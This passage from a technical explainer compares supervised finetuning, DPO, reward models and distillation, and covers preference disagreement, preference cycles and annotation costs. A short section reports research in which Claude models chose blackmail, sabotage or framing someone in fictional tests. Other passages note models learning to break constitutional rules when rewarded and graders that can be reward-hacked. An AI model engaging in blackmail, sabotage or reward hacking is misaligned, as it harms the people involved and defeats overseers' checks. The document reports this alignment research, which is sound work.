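|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | not given |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Differences in reward variance can't explain this gap, because DPO's loss uses only which of two answers ranked higher. Swamy and colleagues also tested several other explanations:

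- Online training might keep the model closer to its reference, but both versions used the same penalty.
- Extra samples might make optimisation easier, but nearly tripling the number of prompts raised the smaller model's online score only from 56.1% to 56.6%.
- Reward models might make better use of varied data. With a narrow dataset, made only from the SFT model's samples and labelled by GPT-4o, online training still raised the DPO model's score from 56.8% to 65.2%.
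- Reward models might generalise better to new kinds of answers. They did, but they also predicted held-out comparisons from the original dataset better, which itself needs explaining.

The remaining explanation is that judging is easier to learn than producing. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a maze. A model can judge a route once it learns that the route should reach the goal without crossing walls, but to produce one it has to know which way to turn in every cell. If networks need less data to learn simple functions, there may be enough comparisons to train a good judge but too few to train a good language model directly. Reward training then searches only among language models that are optimal under some simple judge.

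Several results fit this account. Reward models much smaller than the language model picked the best of several summaries about as well as larger reward models did. The gap between online training and offline DPO also nearly disappeared in two tests designed to make judging as hard as producing. In the first, summaries had only two words, and online training scored 23.2% against 21.9% for offline DPO. In the second, the reward was word overlap with a hidden human summary, so judging required knowing that summary, and anyone who knew it could write it out. Online training scored 0.352 and offline DPO 0.354.

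Another, simpler explanation for the overlap test is that the reward model couldn't learn the hidden summaries, and a poor reward model doesn't help, whatever the reason. The information argument also covers only what the data could teach in principle. Samples from the current model may still give more useful gradients than old comparisons between answers it no longer writes. Adding prompts doesn't test this, because it only shows whether *more* samples help. All these experiments used one kind of task and fairly small models.

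If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging an answer is no simpler than producing one, or when there are enough comparisons to determine the right answer in every case. Swamy and colleagues varied the amount of data and the gap stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points, so their summarisation dataset apparently had far too few comparisons for that.

### When people disagree

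A reward model usually gives each answer one score, even when people disagree about it. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several annotators compared each pair of answers. After setting aside ties and slight preferences, they found that annotators preferred opposite answers in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, style or an ambiguous request, and a minority involved annotators' mistakes.

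Standard reward models scored two answers almost as far apart when annotators were divided as when they agreed. One model that predicted helpfulness on a five-point scale separated the answers by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed and 1.34 points when each answer had strong supporters.

Optimising against a reward model can make a language model almost always give the answer that only a modest majority prefers. Suppose 60% of people prefer B to C, and the reference model gives both equally often. The reward model fits this split by scoring B higher than C by $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$. If the KL penalty has weight $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives B 60% of the time, but at $\beta = 0.1$ it gives B 98% of the time. If each person had instead written a demonstration of their favourite, SFT would have kept the 60–40 split.

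The majority's choice may not have the highest average rating, because comparisons record strength of preference poorly. Suppose the 60% who prefer B rate it at 0.6 and C at 0.5, while the other 40% rate B at 0 and C at 1. The average is 0.36 for B and 0.70 for C, yet B wins 60% of comparisons if everyone always chooses their favourite. Inconsistent choices can reveal more about strength of preference. If people choose B with probability $\sigma(s \times \text{difference in ratings})$ and $s = 5$, the 60% often pick C by chance and the others almost never pick B, so B wins only 38% of comparisons.

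Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, analyse how much average satisfaction can be lost when a model learns from users' comparisons. They divide the best achievable average rating by the one a method achieves, in the worst case. If each user supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a ratio below about $s/2$. With the usual method of fitting a reward model and then training on its rewards, the ratio can reach about $s$, and can grow exponentially with $s$ when the model has to stay close to a reference model. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mixture of answers that wins at least half its comparisons against every other permitted mixture.

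Other methods keep the disagreement in the reward model. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on every annotator's label to predict a distribution of scores. This improved the models' ability to tell disputed pairs from agreed ones by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) also recommends keeping individual labels. MaxMin-RLHF instead trains for the group that the model serves worst. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns, however, that a method can account for diversity and still select one answer where several are acceptable.

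### Preferences that go in circles

Sometimes no set of scores can represent a group's preferences, even when each person's ranking is consistent. Suppose one person ranks three replies A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two thirds of the group prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent a group's preferences exactly when they contain no such cycle.

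Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) work through an example with the same proportions in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. To predict a two-thirds preference in each pair, the reward model would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, each by $\ln 2$. These differences add up to $3 \ln 2$, but score differences around a cycle must sum to zero. The best fit gives all three replies the same score, so the reward gradient among them is zero, even though a majority prefers one reply to the other in every pair.

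Dong and colleagues also show that a more detailed representation of the answers can expose more cycles, because the reward model can distinguish answers that a coarser representation treats as identical. On three real datasets, they often found the lowest loss at an intermediate level of detail. Since a reward model can ignore extra detail, adding it can't raise the best achievable loss. The higher loss beyond the intermediate level must come from how the models were trained or how much data they had.

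AI judges also produce cycles, at rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 in *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of comparisons between long answers. Each of these cycles comes from a single judge contradicting itself, so it makes sense to treat it as an error. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a pipeline that corrects or down-weights comparisons that conflict with a trusted reward model. If the conflicts reflected real differences between people, the same correction would erase those differences.

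A model that takes both answers as input and predicts which one wins can represent a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) splits such predictions into an overall ranking and a cyclic part. On artificial data with one best answer and a cycle among three others, the models learned the best answer before the cycle. For the three people above, Nash learning would give each reply a third of the time. SFT would do the same if each person demonstrated their favourite.

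### When the judgment isn't what people want

All these methods assume that annotators have a preference to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who rated the same or very similar material differently. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version.

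In Ghafouri and colleagues' harm dataset, annotators who were more consistent than the median gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the difference in ratings may be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates nearly everything 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models.

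Even a stable judgment can be a poor proxy. Ghafouri and colleagues mention a health assistant that learns to give answers patients find comforting in the moment, at the expense of what helps them over time. Strong optimisation makes such errors much worse. If a reward model overrates an answer by 0.5, the error multiplies the odds of that answer relative to a correctly scored one at the KL-penalised optimum. The factor is 12 when the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is 0.2 and 22,000 when it is 0.05.

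Demonstrations avoid this kind of runaway error because SFT trains the model to match the proportions of answers in the demonstrations, including the proportion of mistakes. But if demonstrators split 60–40 between two answers, a model that matches the split gives each user one of them at random, even though it might do better to ask what the user wants. A demonstration of the right action is also compatible with many reasons for it, including reasons that would lead to bad actions elsewhere.

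### Combining principles, demonstrations and rewards

Developers can supply some of the missing reasons as written principles. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes how the original Constitutional AI method used them in both kinds of training. For SFT, a model criticised and revised its own answers to harmful requests according to the principles, and the revised answers became demonstrations. For reinforcement finetuning, another model compared pairs of answers using a randomly chosen principle, and these comparisons replaced human judgments of harmlessness.

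*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent combination of demonstrations and rewards at Anthropic, meant to stop Claude models from choosing blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime in fictional tests. The researchers first finetuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 demonstrations in which the model had a similar opportunity to misbehave and didn't take it. This reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Selecting demonstrations by their scores from the preference model used in reward training worked even less well, apparently because those scores were unreliable for such situations.

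Demonstrations that also explained the model's ethical reasoning reduced the rate to about 3%. A much smaller dataset, in which the model advised users facing the dilemma, reduced it to about 1%. To make these answers, Claude rewrote each draft while referring to the relevant part of its constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants it to have. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%. Rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons.

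Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. In one experiment, this lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few of the texts resembled the test. They then applied reinforcement finetuning for harmlessness to models with and without this earlier training. The models with it still did better afterward, and adding more varied system prompts and descriptions of unused tools to the reinforcement finetuning helped further.

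Kutasov and colleagues don't expect principles and demonstrations to make up for bad rewards, such as those from tasks a model can pass by cheating. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found that models trained to follow a written constitution still learned to break its rules when later training rewarded them for doing so.

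## What does each kind of training signal cost?

A demonstration usually costs more than a judgement of the same work, but a model can learn from a demonstration with very little computation. The human work needed for rewards can be cheap, but the model has to generate many answers, and most of them may get the same score. The cheaper choice therefore depends on the price of expert time, the length of the answers and the pass rate.

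### Demonstrations and comparisons

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, contains tasks collected from experienced professionals in 44 occupations. On a subset of 220 tasks, an expert took 404 minutes on average to produce the finished work, which costs $361 at the occupation's median wage. Assessing a model's attempt took another expert 109 minutes, or $86. Judging an attempt therefore cost about a quarter as much as producing the work. But the judgments were noisy, since experts agreed with each other on only 71% of comparisons.

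Both prices are probably too low, because experts with an average of 14 years' experience earn more than the median. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of how lawyers grade legal work, reports typical pay of $100 to $150 an hour for its paid annotators. At those rates, the same hours would cost $670 to $1,010 for the finished work and $180 to $270 for the assessment.

For short answers, the two signals cost about the same. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) cites earlier estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human-written demonstration and $0.67 for a human comparison. In the paper's own GPT-4o-generated data for school mathematics, a demonstration cost $0.0023 and a comparison $0.0011.

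Most of the cost of a comparison is reading time. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, annotators took between ten seconds and five minutes per pair, at $0.10 to $0.70 each, and the team produced 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week. Evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) made a judgement in just under a minute but took about five more minutes to explain it aloud, so the reasons, which a bare comparison omits, cost more to collect than the judgement.

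Asking annotators for more detail can add little time when the reading is already slow. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) timed annotators on pairs of long answers. Choosing the better answer took 419 seconds, and marking liked and disliked passages as well brought the total to 455. Each disliked passage yielded a synthetic pair, so one session produced about ten training pairs instead of one. These ten pairs are worth less than ten separate judgements because they all come from one person's reading of two answers.

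### Rubrics and checkable questions

A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring an answer. In *ProfBench* (2025), professionals spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, which included writing the prompt, writing 15 to 60 criteria and scoring three answers. At $100 to $150 an hour, each task would cost $1,000 to $3,000. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement.

Models can write rubrics cheaply. In *RubiCap* (2026), rubrics for 50,000 images cost about $628, or $0.013 per image, including the sample captions used to write them. The paper puts the price of a human caption at $5 to $10. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses a model to turn a reference answer into 7 to 20 criteria, so a developer who has already paid for a demonstration can get a rubric from it for very little.

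Applying a rubric costs extra because another model has to judge every sampled answer. In *Autorubric* (2026), judging cost about $12 over 50 training steps, using 402 prompts with about seven expert-checked criteria each. The average score on validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, but those validation prompts were also used to choose the best checkpoint.

If a question has a known answer, a program can grade responses by comparing them with that answer, so no judge is needed. The labour depends on whether the question already exists. For *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark built partly from existing questions, annotators took 10 minutes per question and validators 4, which comes to about $1.60 at the base rate of $7 an hour. By contrast, Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, assume $100 for a high-quality item with a verifiable answer.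 They made this rough estimate themselves and consider the possibility that it is ten times too high.

### Interactive environments

An environment for training agents contains the software the model can act on, such as a code repository or a copy of a website, along with tasks and a grader. Generating one automatically is cheap. *EnvScaler* (2026) reports about $1 per environment and $0.06 per scenario within it, and *AutoEnv* (2025) about $4.12 per environment. Only 65 of AutoEnv's 100 attempts passed all its checks. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the full cost at $2.90 to $11.80 per environment, depending on the domain and hardware.

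Leading developers pay far more. For a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at AI developers and companies that build environments. Most prices were between $200 and $2,000 per task. A high-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack could cost about $300,000, and exclusive rights multiplied the price by four or five. According to the industry analysts at SemiAnalysis, a simpler copy of a website often costs about $20,000, which adds $100 per task if the copy is used for 200 tasks.

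The price gap partly reflects the work of making a grader that a model can't cheat. Barber and Denain's interviewees said resistance to reward hacking was the most important sign of quality and took many rounds of testing to achieve. They also complained of many cheap, buggy website copies that were useless for training.

### How long a signal stays useful

| Signal | Usual maker | Cost if people make it | Cost if models make it | When it stops helping |
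|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Expert or stronger model | $0.50–$1 for a short answer; $361 for a long work task | $0.002 | The model matches the demonstrations |
| Comparison | Annotator or AI judge | $0.10–$0.70 for short answers; $86 for a long work task | $0.001 | The model no longer gives similar answers |
| Rubric | Expert or model | $1,000–$3,000, including the prompt and scoring | $0.013 | All likely answers get the same score |
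| Checkable question | Student or expert | $1.60 to check an existing one; perhaps $100 for a new one | – | The pass rate nears 100% |
| Environment task | Engineers and domain experts | $200–$2,000, sometimes plus the software replica | $0.06, plus $1–$12 for the environment | The pass rate nears 100% |

Comparisons go out of date fastest, because they are most informative about the current model's answers. Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model* describes buying preference data for models Hugging Face was training at the time. The data arrived in weekly batches over six weeks, and the team hoped the later batches would bring most of the improvement. A reward model trained on the comparisons can score any number of new answers, but its accuracy may fall as the language model changes.

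Rubrics, checkable questions and environments can score new answers indefinitely, but the scores on a given task eventually stop varying. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a starting pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested retiring a task when the pass rate reaches about 70%. The software lasts longer than the tasks. SemiAnalysis reports that developers buy website copies once, reuse them for later models, and feed records of earlier runs back into training. Successful runs can serve as demonstrations for SFT, which needs only one good example per task and no reliable grader.

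### Dividing a budget between demonstrations and comparisons

Raghavendra and colleagues used over 1,000 training runs to test how to split a fixed annotation budget between SFT examples and comparisons, mostly for DPO. The tasks were summarisation, helpfulness, following precise instructions and school mathematics. Most runs used Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2.5 7B, with checks on models as small as 1 billion parameters. Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, with 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none going to SFT.

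Below 1,000 examples, using only SFT examples worked best. With more examples, it was best to make a larger share of them preference comparisons, often about three quarters. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with 25% for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with 75% for SFT.

Dropping SFT worked badly, especially in mathematics. The base model often answered with a single word or phrase, and even 10,000 comparisons didn't teach it the required step-by-step format. Giving less than 10% of the budget to SFT improved results on GSM8K by 15–20%. In a summary of the work, Raghavendra explains that SFT teaches the style of reasoning, which lets the weaker signal from comparisons improve accuracy. Razin and colleagues' result with demonstrations for 1% of inputs fits this explanation.

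These splits assume that a demonstration and a comparison cost the same. Raghavendra and colleagues then varied the price ratio of demonstrations to comparisons from 10:1 to 1:5 on mathematics and instruction following. SFT alone was worthwhile only with small budgets or when demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons. At the prices in *GDPval*, $100,000 buys 277 demonstrations or 1,163 comparisons, so a demonstration costs about four times as much as a comparison, which is within the range they tested.

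Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments don't cover the main expense of reward training, which is having the model generate answers as it trains. They used DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of answers. Their largest models had 8 billion parameters, and they treated computing costs as small enough to ignore.

### Paying for samples

SFT can process all the tokens of a demonstration in parallel, and each token supplies a target. With an outcome reward, the model must write its answer one token at a time before it gets a single score. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that writing tokens takes much more computing time than reading them, because moving data through memory limits how fast the model can write.

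In reinforcement finetuning, the number of answers the model must generate rises steeply when successes are rare, because few groups of answers then contain both right and wrong ones. The average number needed to get one such mixed group is the group size divided by the probability that a group is mixed.

| Pass rate | Answers per mixed group, groups of 8 | Answers per mixed group, groups of 64 | Tokens per mixed group of 8, at 10,000 per answer |
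|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.1 | 64 | 81,000 |
| 1% | 104 | 135 | 1.0 million |
| 0.01% | 10,004 | 10,032 | 100 million |

SFT on one 10,000-token demonstration processes 10,000 tokens, whatever the model's pass rate. In RL, a model with a pass rate of 0.01% needs about 10,000 attempts to find one success, almost regardless of group size.

OpenAI charges for reinforcement finetuning by training time and for supervised finetuning by the number of tokens in the dataset. Its *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* lists a price of $100 per hour of training for o4-mini.

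Whether human labor or computing costs more depends on the task. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, took $360 of computing to train, or $0.60 for each of its 600 annotated examples. Zhu and Kang estimate that the examples cost $60,000, which is 167 times the computing cost. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from Mechanize, a company that builds environments, of $2,400 of computing for each agent task that leading developers buy, which is more than most of the tasks themselves cost.

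### How much information does an answer's score carry?

Information theory gives an upper limit on what a model can learn from a score. If the pass rate is $p$, a 0/1 reward carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit at a pass rate of 50%, 0.08 at 1% and 0.0015 at 0.01%. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) uses the same measure to show that $k$ sampled answers with 0/1 rewards give at most $k$ bits per prompt. A demonstration carries $-\log_2 p(y|x)$ bits, so an unlikely one carries more. In the three-reply example, a demonstration of C carries 10 bits and the score of one sampled reply only 0.011.

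The gap in information between the two kinds of training is even larger per token. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that next-token prediction supplies about 3 bits per token during most of pretraining. Reasoning models write more than 10,000 tokens for each score they receive, so they get less than 0.0001 bits per token. For agent tasks that take a million tokens, next-token prediction supplies on the order of a million times as much information per token.

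These figures overstate SFT's practical advantage. The estimate of 3 bits is for pretraining text, and demonstrations can be much more predictable. Li and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gives tokens an average probability of 0.81 on mathematics, and a token with that probability carries only 0.3 bits. Many of a demonstration's bits also concern its wording. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* argues that only a fraction of the bits matter for the task, whereas a reward cleanly separates the useful signal from the noise.

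The number of supervised tokens can also far exceed the number of separate things a model learns from them. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that two positions in an answer can produce nearly the same parameter update, while other updates reflect quirks of one particular answer.

### A teacher that scores every token

On-policy distillation gives feedback on every token of the model's own answers. The model being trained, called the student, writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model computes how likely it would have been to write each token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) uses this advantage for token $y_t$:

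$$A_t = \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

When the student gives a token a higher probability than the teacher does, training lowers that probability. The teacher only has to score the student's answer, which is much faster than generating one, and the student can learn from an unfinished answer.

Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with reinforcement learning, then used the result as a teacher for the original base model. The student reached the teacher's level in 7 to 10 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning had taken, and with 50 to 100 times less compute. The student's figures exclude the compute used to train the teacher, so they measure how much compute it takes to pass on a skill rather than discover it.

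The Qwen team reports a similar saving in compute. Both methods started from a model trained by SFT. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU hours and reached 67.6% on AIME 2024, while on-policy distillation took 1,800 GPU hours and reached 74.4%. Training with a teacher also needs fewer prompts. Thinking Machines trained a student on 5,120 of its own answers to a single mathematics problem, and the student came close to the teacher's performance on AIME.

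Teacher feedback doesn't remove the problem of rare answers, though. Suppose the teacher gives replies A, B and C probabilities of 0.005, 0.005 and 0.99, and the student starts with the usual 0.600, 0.399 and 0.001. The average update then has slopes of −0.105 on A, +0.093 on B and +0.012 on C. The slope on C is 12 times as large as with a 0/1 reward but 87 times smaller than with SFT, because the student still has to produce C before the teacher can score it. The difficulty is usually much smaller in a long answer, where it depends on the probability of each token rather than of the whole answer. Thinking Machines still ran SFT first when the student lacked the teacher's skills.

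### Using demonstrations as rewards

A demonstration can also supply a reward. *RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) samples eight answers per prompt and scores each by how close it is in meaning to the demonstration. An embedding model turns both texts into vectors, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between them. The paper trains Llama-8B, Qwen-7B and Qwen-32B on 100,000 examples from each of two instruction datasets, TULU and INFINITY.

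With the smaller of two embedding models, RLSR beat SFT on 9 to 16 of 18 benchmarks, depending on the language model and dataset. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares open-ended answers, Qwen-7B trained on INFINITY won 26.3% of comparisons after RLSR and 21.0% after SFT. Using the same demonstrations for SFT and then RLSR did best, at 30.7%.

RLSR beats SFT on some tests because SFT made the model worse. After training on TULU, Qwen-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 81.5% to 73.5% with SFT and rose to 83.2% with RLSR. On the HumanEval programming test, however, SFT raised the score from 56.7% to 65.2%, while RLSR left it at 56.7%. The comparison also favours RLSR somewhat, because its learning rate was tuned for each model family, while all the SFT runs used the same one.

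RLSR needs much more compute than SFT because the model writes eight answers for each demonstration. Similarity is also an imperfect reward, since two solutions that differ only in the final number can have nearly the same meaning vector even though one is wrong.

### A worked budget

Suppose a company wants a model to prepare spreadsheet analyses whose final figures a program can check, and it already has 1,000 prompts. The calculation makes these assumptions:

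- An expert demonstration costs $361, the average in *GDPval*, and a verified answer with its checking program costs $100.
- The model writes 10,000 tokens per answer at $2 per million tokens, or $0.02 per answer.
- Reward training uses groups of eight and needs ten mixed groups per prompt. The pass rate stays at its starting value, which overstates the cost when training succeeds.
- SFT on 50 demonstrations raises any lower pass rate to 10%, and the computing for SFT costs nothing.
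- All three plans produce an equally good model.

| Starting pass rate | SFT on 1,000 demonstrations | Reward training alone | 50 demonstrations, then reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $361,000 | $102,000 | $120,000 |
| 1% | $361,000 | $121,000 | $121,000 |
| 0.1% | $361,000 | $301,000 | $121,000 |
| 0.01% | $361,000 | $2,101,000 | $121,000 |

Reward training alone is cheapest above a pass rate of about 1%. Below that, the 50 demonstrations cost $18,000 but save more than that in computing. If the company had to choose between pure SFT and pure reward training, SFT would be cheaper below a pass rate of about 0.08%, or one success in 1,300 attempts.

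When answers are longer, reward training needs a much higher pass rate to be cheaper than SFT. If each answer took a million tokens and cost $2, reward training alone would need a pass rate above about 11%. The mixed plan would cost $399,000, more than SFT on all 1,000 prompts. Because it also includes the cost of 50 demonstrations, it would be cheaper than SFT only if the demonstrations raised the pass rate to about 13%.

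The price of the check matters just as much. Many of the agent tasks that Barber and Denain describe cost more than $361, and at those prices SFT is cheaper at every pass rate if the company trains only one model. But a $1,000 task used to train four successive models costs $250 per model. The company could reuse its demonstrations too, but once a model works as well as the experts who wrote them, only the check can help it improve further.
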